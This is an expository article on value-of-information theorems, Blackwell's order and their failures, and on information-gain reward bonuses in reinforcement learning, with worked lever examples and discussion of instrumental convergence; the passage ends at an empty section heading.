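# Value-of-Information Theorems and Terminal Information-Gain Rewards

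## Two reasons an agent might seek information

In decision theory, the value of information is the increase in expected utility that an agent gets from learning something before it acts. By a well-known theorem, this value is never negative for free information, meaning true information that takes no resources to get and whose acquisition changes nothing else. Information in this sense is valuable as a means to better choices. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, some designers reward their agents for learning itself, whether or not what they learn helps with anything else. Such a reward, called a terminal information reward, makes information an end in itself.

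Philosophers say information has instrumental value to someone who checks the forecast to decide what to pack, and final (or terminal) value to someone who spends an evening reading about the coinage of a vanished empire and may have no use for what they learn. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sakes, and instrumental goals as whatever serves them. People can value something in both ways, and they usually value information in both. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), humans find exploring and learning rewarding in themselves, and their curiosity is also useful to them.

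The standard theory deliberately leaves out the second kind of value. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that the usual formal models assume knowledge has no final value, and he lists this among the idealizations that often fail in the real world. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) also sets curiosity aside and treats a piece of information as valuable because of how someone may use it.

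Evidence can therefore change an agent's beliefs and still have no value. Liang (2022), *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, includes an exercise in which two states are equally likely, the agent earns 1 for naming the true one, and a test gives the right answer three times in four. Running the test once raises the agent's chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4. A second, independent run always changes the agent's beliefs, raising its confidence to 90% if the results agree and returning it to even odds if they conflict. But the chance of success stays at 3/4, because the agent would give the same answer anyway when the results agree, and switching answers would not improve its chances when they conflict.

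### Beliefs, utilities and bits

Suppose an agent stands before two levers. One pays 1, the other pays 0, and the agent may pull one lever, once. It thinks the left lever is the paying one with probability 90%. That 90% is its prior, its probability before it observes anything further. The probability it holds after an observation is its posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{observation}) = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{state})\; P(\text{state})}{P(\text{observation})}$$

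Suppose a hint names the paying lever correctly 80% of the time, whichever lever pays. The probability that the right lever pays and the hint is "right" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that the left lever pays but the hint is "right" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The posterior for the left lever after a "right" hint is therefore 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 69%. After a "left" hint, it is about 97%.

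The agent expects to hear "left" 74% of the time and "right" 26% of the time, and the average of the two posteriors, with those weights, is exactly 90%, the same as its current belief. This holds for any evidence. An agent can expect its belief to change, but not to rise or fall on average. If it did expect that, as Liang suggests, it should already have changed its belief.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility here is the payoff, pulling the left lever has an expected utility of 0.9 and pulling the right one 0.1, so an expected-utility maximizer with no further information pulls the left. Calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer describes how it chooses means. As Tarsney stresses, it leaves the agent's goals completely open, and knowing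 things is as admissible a goal as any other.

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin that nobody has looked at carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and ten such coins carry 10. The agent's 90-to-10 belief about the levers carries only about 0.47 bits because the agent is already fairly sure, and a belief held with certainty would carry none. Some authors use natural logarithms and count in nats, which only rescales every quantity by the same factor.

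Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is, but not how much that uncertainty matters for its utility. A bit of uncertainty about which lever gives a reward counts as much as a bit about a coin someone tossed last year. Most of the problems with rewarding agents for information come from this omission.

### Rewards, policies and bonuses

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses the standard reinforcement learning setup for an agent that acts many times. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, but an agent that is still learning about its environment needs a policy that depends on everything it has seen so far.

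The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{t+1}$$

The discount factor γ sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 10. Learning usually reduces reward now and increases it later, so an agent with a lower γ has less reason to investigate.

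The task reward is the part that expresses what the designer wants done. Many authors call it the extrinsic reward. A bonus is an extra reward that the designer adds on top, usually to encourage exploration, and the literature calls it intrinsic reward, intrinsic motivation or pseudo-reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the common form:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \eta\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

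Here η sets the strength of the bonus, and the designer may shrink it during training. With η = 0.5, a step that earns a task reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.4 gives the agent a total reward of 1.2. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes a weighted sum of task reward and bonus as a common choice.

Terminal information rewards are bonuses for surprise, reduced uncertainty or some other measure of learning. An agent may receive one alongside a task reward or as its only reward. Many other bonuses have nothing to do with information. For example, a designer who wants a robot to dribble a ball may reward it for staying close to the ball.

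For now, an agent "with" a given reward means an ideal agent that maximizes that reward exactly. What a trained network ends up pursuing is a separate, harder question.

### Four sources of information

Back to the two levers. Before pulling one, the agent may consult any of four sources, each at a price in the same units as the payoff:

- (A) an oracle that names the paying lever and is never wrong;
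- (B) the hint that is right 80% of the time;
- (C) a ledger recording ten past flips of a fair coin, which bear on nothing the agent can do;
- (D) a screen that shows fresh random bits for as long as the agent cares to watch.

The agent knows all of this in advance, including that the screen is fair and that neither the ledger nor the screen is connected to the levers. Which sources would it pay for, and how much?

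An agent that cares only about the lever's payoff values each source for how much it would help the agent choose better. An agent with only a terminal information reward treats the levers as one more thing to be uncertain about, and they account for just 0.47 bits, compared with 10 in the ledger. An agent that receives both rewards has to trade one against the other at a rate the designer set by choosing η. The oracle is the easy case, since both kinds of agent have some reason to consult it, while the hint is more complicated than it looks.

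It is not obvious what an agent learns from the screen. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains two remarks about random sources that are both right, depending on what the agent is learning about. One is that at a source of noise, an agent's prediction error stays high while its information gain, the change in its beliefs, is small. The other is that a fair die yields ln 6 nats of information gain on every throw, about 2.6 bits, so an agent rewarded for information gain could stay beside the die indefinitely. The first applies if the agent is learning how the die is weighted and how it behaves, because an agent that already knows the die is fair has nothing left to find out. The second applies if each new face counts as a fact to learn, because there is then always more to learn. The ledger, unlike the screen, has ten fixed flips, so an agent learns nothing more after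 reading it once.

### Why the difference matters for AI

Information is useful for almost any goal. Bostrom made this part of his instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Tarsney makes the point more precise by imagining an agent whose utilities over outcomes are drawn at random, with no outcome favored over another. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have before. It may add options, because the agent can now make plans that depend on what it learns. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with strictly more options.

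Bostrom notes several limits to this result. Information is almost never free, and most real choices open some possibilities while closing others. He adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and that there is no general reason to expect an agent to seek knowledge that is useless to it. Even so, an AI system that searches files, runs tests and asks questions before it acts is doing what a competent agent would do under nearly any goal, so the searching alone is very little evidence of which goal the system has.

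Paying for the ledger would be more revealing, but an observer would still have to be sure that the agent itself considers the ledger useless. An agent that half suspects the coin flips are related to the levers may read them for instrumental reasons, and the two motives would look the same from outside.

People often confuse these two reasons when they think about AI. The essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes three things called curiosity: something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution used to produce certain behavior, and the behavior itself, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until it makes sense. A capable AI will probably need the behavior, but that does not imply it will value curiosity for its own sake, and the essay suggests that it probably will not.

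Two commenters on the essay disagree about whether capable agents will value information for its own sake. One argues that an agent trained to explore optimally could look curious to a naive observer while placing "zero intrinsic value on information", and would investigate only where doing so was worthwhile. The other grants that a superintelligent planner could reason its way to curious behavior, but asks how a system would become that capable. Adding a curiosity drive to the reward is effective during training, this commenter argues, so powerful systems will have such drives by default unless their makers work to avoid it. Either way, the essay is right that needing a behavior does not entail valuing it. What training produces is an empirical question, and the second commenter's view is supported by the fact that designers deliberately build in such drives.

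There are good reasons to reward an agent for gaining information. In many tasks the reward is sparse, and an agent that learns only from that reward may go a very long time without learning anything. Lidayan and colleagues note that commonly used learning algorithms do not account for the value of information on their own, so a bonus for new experience can help make up for this. Such bonuses can also work in practice. In the experiments of *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents rewarded for information gain explored more thoroughly than agents rewarded for novelty.

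But an information bonus is a good substitute for the value of information only to the extent that the two match. A bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a bonus that persists may pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task. The standard example is an agent that earns reward for whatever it fails to predict, and so keeps watching a television that changes channels at random. Its history of observations contains more and more information, but by the definition of Lidayan and colleagues, that information has zero value if it cannot help the agent earn more task reward.

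A reward for surprise can fail even as a way of gathering evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose alarm may ring once, after a delay the agent does not know, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. Play keeps the display running, with digits and colors that follow a random rule the agent already knows, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring.

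An agent that inspects loses nothing of substance by missing the display, since it could imitate the display with a few coin flips. An agent that plays loses information it cannot replace, because silence up to any finite time is compatible with both a later alarm and no alarm. Yet if the agent is rewarded for surprising observations, the best policies are exactly those that skip inspection. This holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1, because the display keeps producing reward.

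Some information rewards avoid this failure. Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with some prior probability, a reward equal to the undiscounted total of information gained is always higher for strictly better exploration, meaning exploration that gives better evidence about which world is the actual one. The usefulness of that evidence depends on the task, and an agent whose task has nothing to do with alarms could leave the machine alone.

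## Why free information never lowers expected utility

An agent that cares only about its task can act now on its current beliefs, or observe something first and then act on its updated beliefs. If the information is free, observing first never has lower expected utility than acting now, as calculated from the agent's current beliefs. This theorem holds for any prior, utility function and set of available acts.

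The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility under its new beliefs. Looking must not change the states or the available acts. These conditions can fail, but they hold for the two levers.

### The proof

Write *s* for a possible state of the world, *a* for an act, *o* for an observation, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of an act in a state. The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through it line by line. An agent that acts now can expect

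$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

An agent that looks first chooses a best act separately for each observation:

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_o P(o)\, \max_a \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,u(a,s)$$

The factor *P*(*o*) does not depend on the act, so it can move inside the maximum. By Bayes' rule, *P*(*o*)*P*(*s* | *o*) equals *P*(*s*)*P*(*o* | *s*), which gives

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_o \max_a\, g(a,o), \qquad g(a,o) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(o \mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

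Exactly one of the observations will occur, so in each state their probabilities add up to 1. Inserting that sum into the first formula changes nothing:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_o g(a,o)$$

The two formulas now differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990). Let *a*\* be the act the agent would choose now. For each observation, the best act does at least as well as *a*\*, so max *g*(*a*, *o*) ≥ *g*(*a*\*, *o*). Adding these inequalities over all observations gives *V*<sub>look</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>now</sub>.

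The step with *a*\* is the formal version of the point that an agent can always ignore free information.

### What the four sources are worth

With the levers, *g*(*a*, *o*) is the probability that a source gives answer *o* and lever *a* turns out to pay. For the oracle (A) and the 80% hint (B), these probabilities are:

| | A: "left" | A: "right" | B: "left" | B: "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the left lever | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
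| Pull the right lever | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

An agent that does not look must stick to one row, and the left row adds up to 0.90 for either source. An agent that looks can take the larger number in each column. This gives 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 with the oracle, so the oracle is worth 0.1. It gives 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90 with the hint, so the hint is worth nothing.

The hint changes the agent's beliefs, but even after a "right" hint the left lever has a 69% chance of paying, so the agent should still pull it.

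The ledger (C) and the screen (D) are worth 0 because whatever they show is equally likely whichever lever gives the payoff, so the agent stays at 90% after seeing it. An agent that cares only about the payoff would therefore give up at most 0.1 of it for the oracle and nothing for the other three.

If both possible payoffs were 1,000 times larger, every entry in the table would be too, even though the agent's uncertainty about the levers would be the same. The oracle would be worth 100, and the other three sources would still be worth 0.

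Even when true information doesn't lower expected utility, it can lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors has a utility of 8, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so they plan to stay in. Suppose it is windy, but they learn only that it is not raining. The expected utility of going out rises to 10, so they go out and get 6 instead of 8.

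Learning whether it was raining still had a positive expected value. It would raise utility by 6 on a sunny day, lower it by 2 on a windy day and leave it unchanged on a rainy day, for an average gain of 4/3.

### When the value is above zero

Information has positive value only if it could change which act is best, and the exact condition has to allow for ties. Torsell states that the inequality is strict unless the same set of acts is best after every observation, but this slightly too broad condition counts some worthless information as valuable. Suppose the agent is 80% sure of the left lever and receives a hint from source B. After a "left" hint, only the left lever would be best, while a contrary hint would leave the agent at even odds, with both levers best. The set of best acts therefore depends on the hint, but the hint is worth nothing because switching at even odds gains nothing.

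De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information has positive value if and only if, with positive probability, some act that was optimal beforehand becomes suboptimal.

A graph makes this easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that the left lever pays. The best expected payoff the agent can get by acting on that belief is

$$v(p) = \max(p,\; 1-p)$$

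which is a V with its lowest point at *p* = 0.5. A source splits the current belief into several possible posteriors that average back to it, and the expected payoff after looking is the average height of the V at those posteriors. The V is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, so this average is never below the height at the current belief. The oracle splits 0.9 into 0 and 1, the two tips of the V, where the height is 1. The hint splits 0.9 into about 0.69 and 0.97, which lie on the same straight arm, and averaging along a straight line gains nothing.

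For this agent, a single hint is worth something only if it is right more than 90% of the time, because otherwise the agent would trust its own belief over a contrary hint. A 95% hint would be worth 0.05. The prior matters as much as the accuracy. An agent that started at even odds would value the 80% hint at 0.3, and even a 51% hint at 0.01. De Lara and Gossner explain that information is most valuable when it breaks a tie between acts, and that a small amount can then be enough.

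A source that is worth nothing alone can also be worth something when combined with another. If the agent could get two independent 80% hints before choosing, two "right" answers would make the right lever the better choice, by a joint probability of 0.064 to 0.036. The pair is worth the difference, 0.028, although each hint alone is worth 0.

### Where the theorem came from

Good was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 about betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. If a probability is just a relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct, and Ayer asked why the bettor should use the second. Torsell traces the puzzle to C. D. Broad in 1914 and to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 called it "highly perplexing".

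Good argued that using more evidence never lowers expected utility if the evidence is free. He applied this to evidence the bettor already has by treating it as a record and consulting the record as a free observation.

Others had found the theorem before him. Leonard Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s in two manuscript pages he never published. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published an argument of the same kind in 1931. She compared two people who choose from the same gambles before each of a long series of events, where one person knows more about each event than the other.

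Torsell illustrates her argument with coins from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. 40% of the coins are red, so the average over the bag is 50%. Each bettor may bet 1 unit on heads or tails at even money. A bettor who can't see the colors expects to break even. One who can see them bets on heads for red and tails for blue, and expects to win 0.48 units per flip. The better-informed bettor could always place the same bet as the other, and has reason to choose differently only when another bet looks better.

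Historians of the theorem differ on how much of it to credit to Hosiasson. Pettigrew credits her with the theorem itself and with a more general result, that a finer-grained observation is worth at least as much as a coarser one. Torsell is more cautious because, on his reading, her result covers one highly structured betting problem and relies on puzzling assumptions about how often events occur, while Good's holds for any decision.

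### Evidence that is not certain

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns each observation for certain. Suppose instead that the agent hears the hint over a bad telephone line and is only 95% sure that the word was "left". Under Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases, called probability kinematics, the agent changes its probabilities for what the hint was but keeps its probabilities for the levers given each possible hint. Its confidence in the left lever becomes 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.69, or about 96%.

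Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to agents that update in this way. As Skyrms reports the argument, Graves describes the evidence by its effect on the agent, since there may be no sentence for what the agent heard. Before the call, the agent can list the sets of probabilities it might end up with. If it regards the call as a legitimate way to learn, its current beliefs satisfy

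$$P(q \mid P_{\text{later}} = p^*) = p^*(q)$$

for any claim *q* about the levers. On the supposition that it will end up 96% sure of the left lever, for example, the agent is 96% sure of it now. "I will end up with these probabilities" can then play the part of the observation *o* in Good's proof.

Skyrms goes further and drops Jeffrey's rule as well. The trust condition alone guarantees that the agent's expected later belief equals its current one, and the convexity of *v* does the rest:

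$$\mathbb{E}[v(P_{\text{later}})] \;\ge\; v(\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{later}}]) = v(P_{\text{now}})$$

The argument does not depend on what causes the change in belief. It even applies to an agent that receives no new data and only thinks a question over, if the agent trusts its own thinking in this sense.

### Comparing one source with another

So far we have compared looking with not looking. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one information source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem. The resulting ranking of sources is called the Blackwell order.

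The answer depends on what economists call garbling, which means adding noise to a source's output without any further access to the truth. Hint B is a garbling of the oracle, because anyone who has the oracle's answer can produce an equally good hint by reversing that answer at random one time in five. In the same way, reversing one answer in six turns a 95% hint into an 80% hint. In general, source B is a garbling of source A if there is some fixed rule *γ* for replacing A's outputs at random such that, in every state *s*,

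$$P_B(o' \mid s) = \sum_o \gamma(o' \mid o)\, P_A(o \mid s)$$

By Blackwell's theorem, information source A is at least as valuable as source B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A, meaning that B's signal can be produced from A's, possibly by adding noise, without any further information about the state. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes this as a single order with two meanings, one about how useful the sources are and the other about whether one can be made from the other.

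One direction is easy to prove, because an agent with the better source can add the noise to its signal and then do whatever it would have done with the worse source.

For the other direction, Liang considers every pattern of behavior that a source makes possible, where a pattern gives the probability of each act in each state. If B is not a garbling of A, then B makes some pattern possible that A does not. The patterns possible with A form a closed convex set, so a hyperplane can separate them from this pattern. Using the hyperplane's coefficients as payoffs gives a decision problem in which B is strictly better than A.

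In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved the easy direction in general but the harder one only for two states, leaving the other cases open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with settling the case of finitely many outcomes and removed that restriction.

The theorem about free information is a special case, because a source that gives the same output whatever happens is a garbling of every other source. Every source is therefore worth at least as much as no information.

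Most pairs of sources have no ranking at all. Suppose the agent can consult either a lamp or a buzzer. The lamp always lights when the right lever pays, but also lights half the time when the left one does. The buzzer never sounds when the left lever pays, but sounds only half the time when the right one does. The agent is still 90% sure of the left lever. The value of each source depends on the payoffs:

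| | Lamp | Buzzer |
|---|---|---|
| The paying lever pays 1, whichever it is | 0 | 0.05 |
| The right lever pays 20 if it is the paying one | 0.45 | 0 |

With equal payoffs, the agent pulls the left lever by default, and only the buzzer gives it strong enough evidence to switch. With the larger prize on the right, it pulls the right lever by default, since a 10% chance of 20 is worth more than a 90% chance of 1, and only an unlit lamp gives it strong enough evidence to switch. The same difficulty arises with medical tests. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains that the relative value of two sources can change with the level of risk at which a doctor intervenes, so there may be no ranking that holds in every context.

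Therefore, no single number can represent the Blackwell order. Liang makes this point about the variance of the agent's posterior beliefs, which ranks every pair of sources, including some that Blackwell's order does not rank. The same is true of a measure in bits. Whatever the payoffs are, the buzzer reduces the agent's uncertainty about the levers by about 0.19 bits on average, and the lamp by about 0.09. An agent rewarded for bits would choose the buzzer both times, even when only the lamp could help it earn more.

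### Information as a common instrumental goal

Because the theorem holds for any utility function, it supports Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek information. Blackwell's theorem also implies that, under the same conditions, none of them has a reason to refuse a free upgrade from the hint to the oracle.

But the theorem guarantees only that the value of free information is at least zero, and for much information it is exactly zero. In Pettigrew's reading, an agent is always permitted to take free evidence, but is required to take it only when it might show that the agent's current choice is not the best. An agent that leaves the ledger unread is therefore rational. If reading it reduced the payoff by even a thousandth of a unit, an agent interested only in the payoff would refuse.

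The theorem also does not determine how many goals give a particular piece of information positive value, which depends on the decisions the agent faces. The oracle is worth 0.1 to an agent that may pull either lever, and nothing to one that can reach only the left lever. A source that is relevant to many kinds of decisions, such as an accurate map of the building, will be useful for a wide range of goals. For narrower sources, an agent's goals and circumstances determine whether it wants the information and sometimes, as with the lamp and the buzzer, which source it wants.

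## When the theorem fails

Good's proof is valid, so free information can lower expected utility only where one of his assumptions is false. He assumes that:

1. looking does not change the state of the world, what anyone else does, or how much the agent values each outcome;
2. the agent will update by Bayes' rule, and is certain of this;
3. the agent maximizes expected utility, both now and after looking;
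4. the agent has one exact probability for each state;
5. after looking, the agent knows exactly what it has observed.

In most of the counterexamples, the theorem fails because the agent can foresee that it will not want to ignore what it learns, even though it will still be free to.

### When looking changes the situation

A reader halfway through a novel may sensibly decline a friend's offer to reveal the ending, even though the information is true and the friend charges nothing. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, argue that such information is not really free, because knowing the ending makes the rest of the book less enjoyable.

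Information can also carry a cost when other people respond to what an agent knows. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which an agent and a partner choose at the same time. The partner can play safe and get 1, or cooperate, which brings 2 if the agent is cautious and 0 otherwise. The agent can be cautious or bet on one of two equally likely states of the world. In one version of the game, the agent's payoffs are:

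| | Partner plays safe | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cautious | 1 | 2 |
| Agent bets on the right state | 1.5 | 3 |
| Agent bets on the wrong state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that does not know the state would average only 0.75 or 1.5 by betting, depending on what the partner does, so it is cautious. The partner foresees this and cooperates, and both get 2. An agent that knows the state will always bet on the right one, so a partner who knows that the agent is informed plays safe, and the agent gets 1.5. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to stay ignorant, as long as the partner could see that it was ignorant. Learning the state secretly would benefit the agent, because the partner would still cooperate and the agent would get 3.

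George Akerlof's used-car market is a similar case. Buyers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones may refuse to buy, so the dealer might sell more by knowing as little as they do.

The novel and the game can fairly be described as cases where information brings an overlooked loss of this sort, and an agent who counts the loss properly can still trust the theorem. Defenders of the theorem often say the same of every apparent exception, but this description fits less well when an agent's own choice is evidence about the state, as in Newcomb's problem. There, a predictor that is right 90% of the time has already filled a closed box. It put in $1,000,000 if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box, which holds $1,000.

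Evidential decision theory ranks each act by the expected value of the outcome, given that the agent performs it. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. But if the agent looks into the closed box before choosing, it will take both, because doing so brings $1,000 more whatever it sees. Looking first is therefore worth only $101,000, and an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed, even though looking doesn't change what is inside.

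Causal decision theorists, who rank acts by what they bring about, see this as a fault in evidential reasoning. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so a causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks, and she loses nothing by looking. But switching to causal decision theory does not always restore the theorem. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* cites Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) and Maher (1990) on how Good's argument fails under both theories when acts and states are not independent.

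### Agents that distrust their later selves

Good values each observation at the expected utility of the act that is best given that observation. The agent gets this much only if it then chooses that act. Neth's more general formula uses the acts the agent expects to choose:

$$\text{Value} = \sum_o P(o) \sum_a P(\text{choose } a \mid o) \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,u(a,s) \;-\; V_{\text{now}}$$

This formula holds when the agent's possible mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best. If the agent is certain to update by Bayes' rule, it gives the same value as Good's. Otherwise the value can be negative.

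In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she prefers not to bet. Seeing the first flip should make no difference to her. But suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance she would commit the gambler's fallacy. After seeing heads, for example, she would become 90% sure of tails and bet on it. By her current beliefs, that bet is worth −$0.50, so seeing the first flip is worth −$0.10.

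Ann may also have reason to refuse information that could help her. In a second example the coin has an unknown bias, and a first head makes a second head 2/3 likely. Ann can now bet $1 at even money, which is worth about $0.33 to her if she bets on the side that came up first. She can also make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −$2. If ε is the probability that she will overreact to the first flip and make the reckless bet, seeing that flip is worth

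$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon$$

This is negative when ε is more than 1/7. (Neth has an overreacting Ann become 90% sure, but at that level the two bets are tied, so she would have to be slightly surer for the example to work.)

The example only requires Ann to think that she might commit these fallacies, even if she never does. Neth argues that a rational agent may have to update by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't have to be certain that it will, since people have strokes and any physical agent, including an AI, can malfunction. Neth also proves that if the possible mistakes are unrelated to which act is best, any such doubt, however small, makes some information harmful in some decision problem. Such doubt never makes information more valuable. In Ann's second example, though, she is still better off looking if her doubt is small.

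Neth uses the same idea to explain some ordinary habits. A teacher may grade papers without seeing the names because they would give too much weight to a student's earlier A. An investor may avoid checking a portfolio every day for fear of reading a trend into small fluctuations. Someone may refuse to listen to a manipulative person even when everything that person says is true.

### Agents that avoid risk

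The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory for agents that give extra weight to how badly things could go. The agent lists an option's possible utilities from worst to best, *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>n</sub>. It starts with the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well:

$$\text{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

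This is called risk-weighted expected utility. It is the same as ordinary expected utility when *r*(*p*) = *p*, but *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives unlikely improvements much less weight.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, apply the theory to a famous pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais. In the first, an agent holds one of 100 numbered tickets, each equally likely, and chooses between two lotteries:

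| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky lottery | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars and let *r*(*p*) = *p*². The safe lottery is worth 1,000. The risky one has a 99% chance of paying at least $1,000 and a 10% chance of paying $2,000, so it is worth

$$0 + 0.99^2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.10^2 \times 1{,}000 = 990.10$$

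The agent therefore prefers the safe lottery. Before it chooses, someone offers to tell it, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If the answer is yes, the safe lottery is still worth 1,000, but the risky one is now worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so the agent will switch. If the answer is no, both lotteries pay $1,000.

An agent that accepts the offer receives what the risky lottery pays on its ticket, whichever ticket it holds. Accepting is therefore also worth $990.10, and the agent would pay up to $9.90 not to be told. An expected-utility maximizer has no such conflict because it values the risky lottery at $1,090 and takes it with or without the information.

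In Allais's second choice, tickets 12–100 pay nothing in either lottery, and the same risk-avoiding agent prefers the risky lottery, by 20 to 12.10. Many people have this pair of preferences, but it violates expected utility theory, under which whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that under any theory that allows violations of this principle, an agent will sometimes avoid free evidence.

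Some critics, including Wakker, take this as a reason to reject such theories. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues instead that evidence always carries some risk of misleading, and that the chance of better guidance does not always make up for it. She also suggests that avoiding evidence might be a rational way to get what one wants but an irrational way to form beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that the two cannot be separated so neatly, because an agent that may be cautious about money may also be cautious about the accuracy of its beliefs. Avoiding evidence can then be right even for an agent that cares only about accuracy. They leave open whether this counts against caution or in favor of ignorance.

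### Beliefs without exact probabilities

An agent may know too little to settle on a single probability. We can then represent its beliefs with the set of probabilities it takes seriously. Bradley and Steele imagine two urns of ten marbles each. The urns together hold ten black marbles and ten white, divided in some unknown way. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

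However the marbles are divided, the probability of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 1. Then the agent learns which urn the coin selected. Either urn may hold anything from no black marbles to ten, so the probability of black now ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet from −1 to 3. This effect is called dilation, where evidence makes a belief less precise whatever the evidence turns out to be. An agent that always picks the option with the best worst case would take the bet before learning about the urn but refuse it afterward, so it would pay up to 1 not to learn.

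Wheeler uses a similar example to argue against the claim that every exception to the theorem involves a hidden cost. An agent thinks Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is somewhere between 10% and 90%. It must either pay €0.50 or accept a bet tied to a fair coin, which it can see flipped for free. No other player is involved. The bet wins €1 if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany does not. Otherwise it loses €1. Before the flip, the bet's expected value is exactly 0, so the agent prefers it to paying. Once the agent has seen the coin, the bet's worst-case expected value is −€0.80 whichever side came up, so the cautious agent pays the €0.50.

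If the agent's later change of mind counted as a cost, no example could ever count against the theorem. Ye refuses to define cost that broadly for this reason in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. Wheeler's objection is sound but limited, since his example depends on the worst-case rule as well as on imprecise beliefs. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule that, roughly, excludes an option only if another is better according to every probability in the set. They prove that an agent following this rule may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to.

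In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent wants to predict, because ignoring it prevents dilation.

### Not knowing what one has learned

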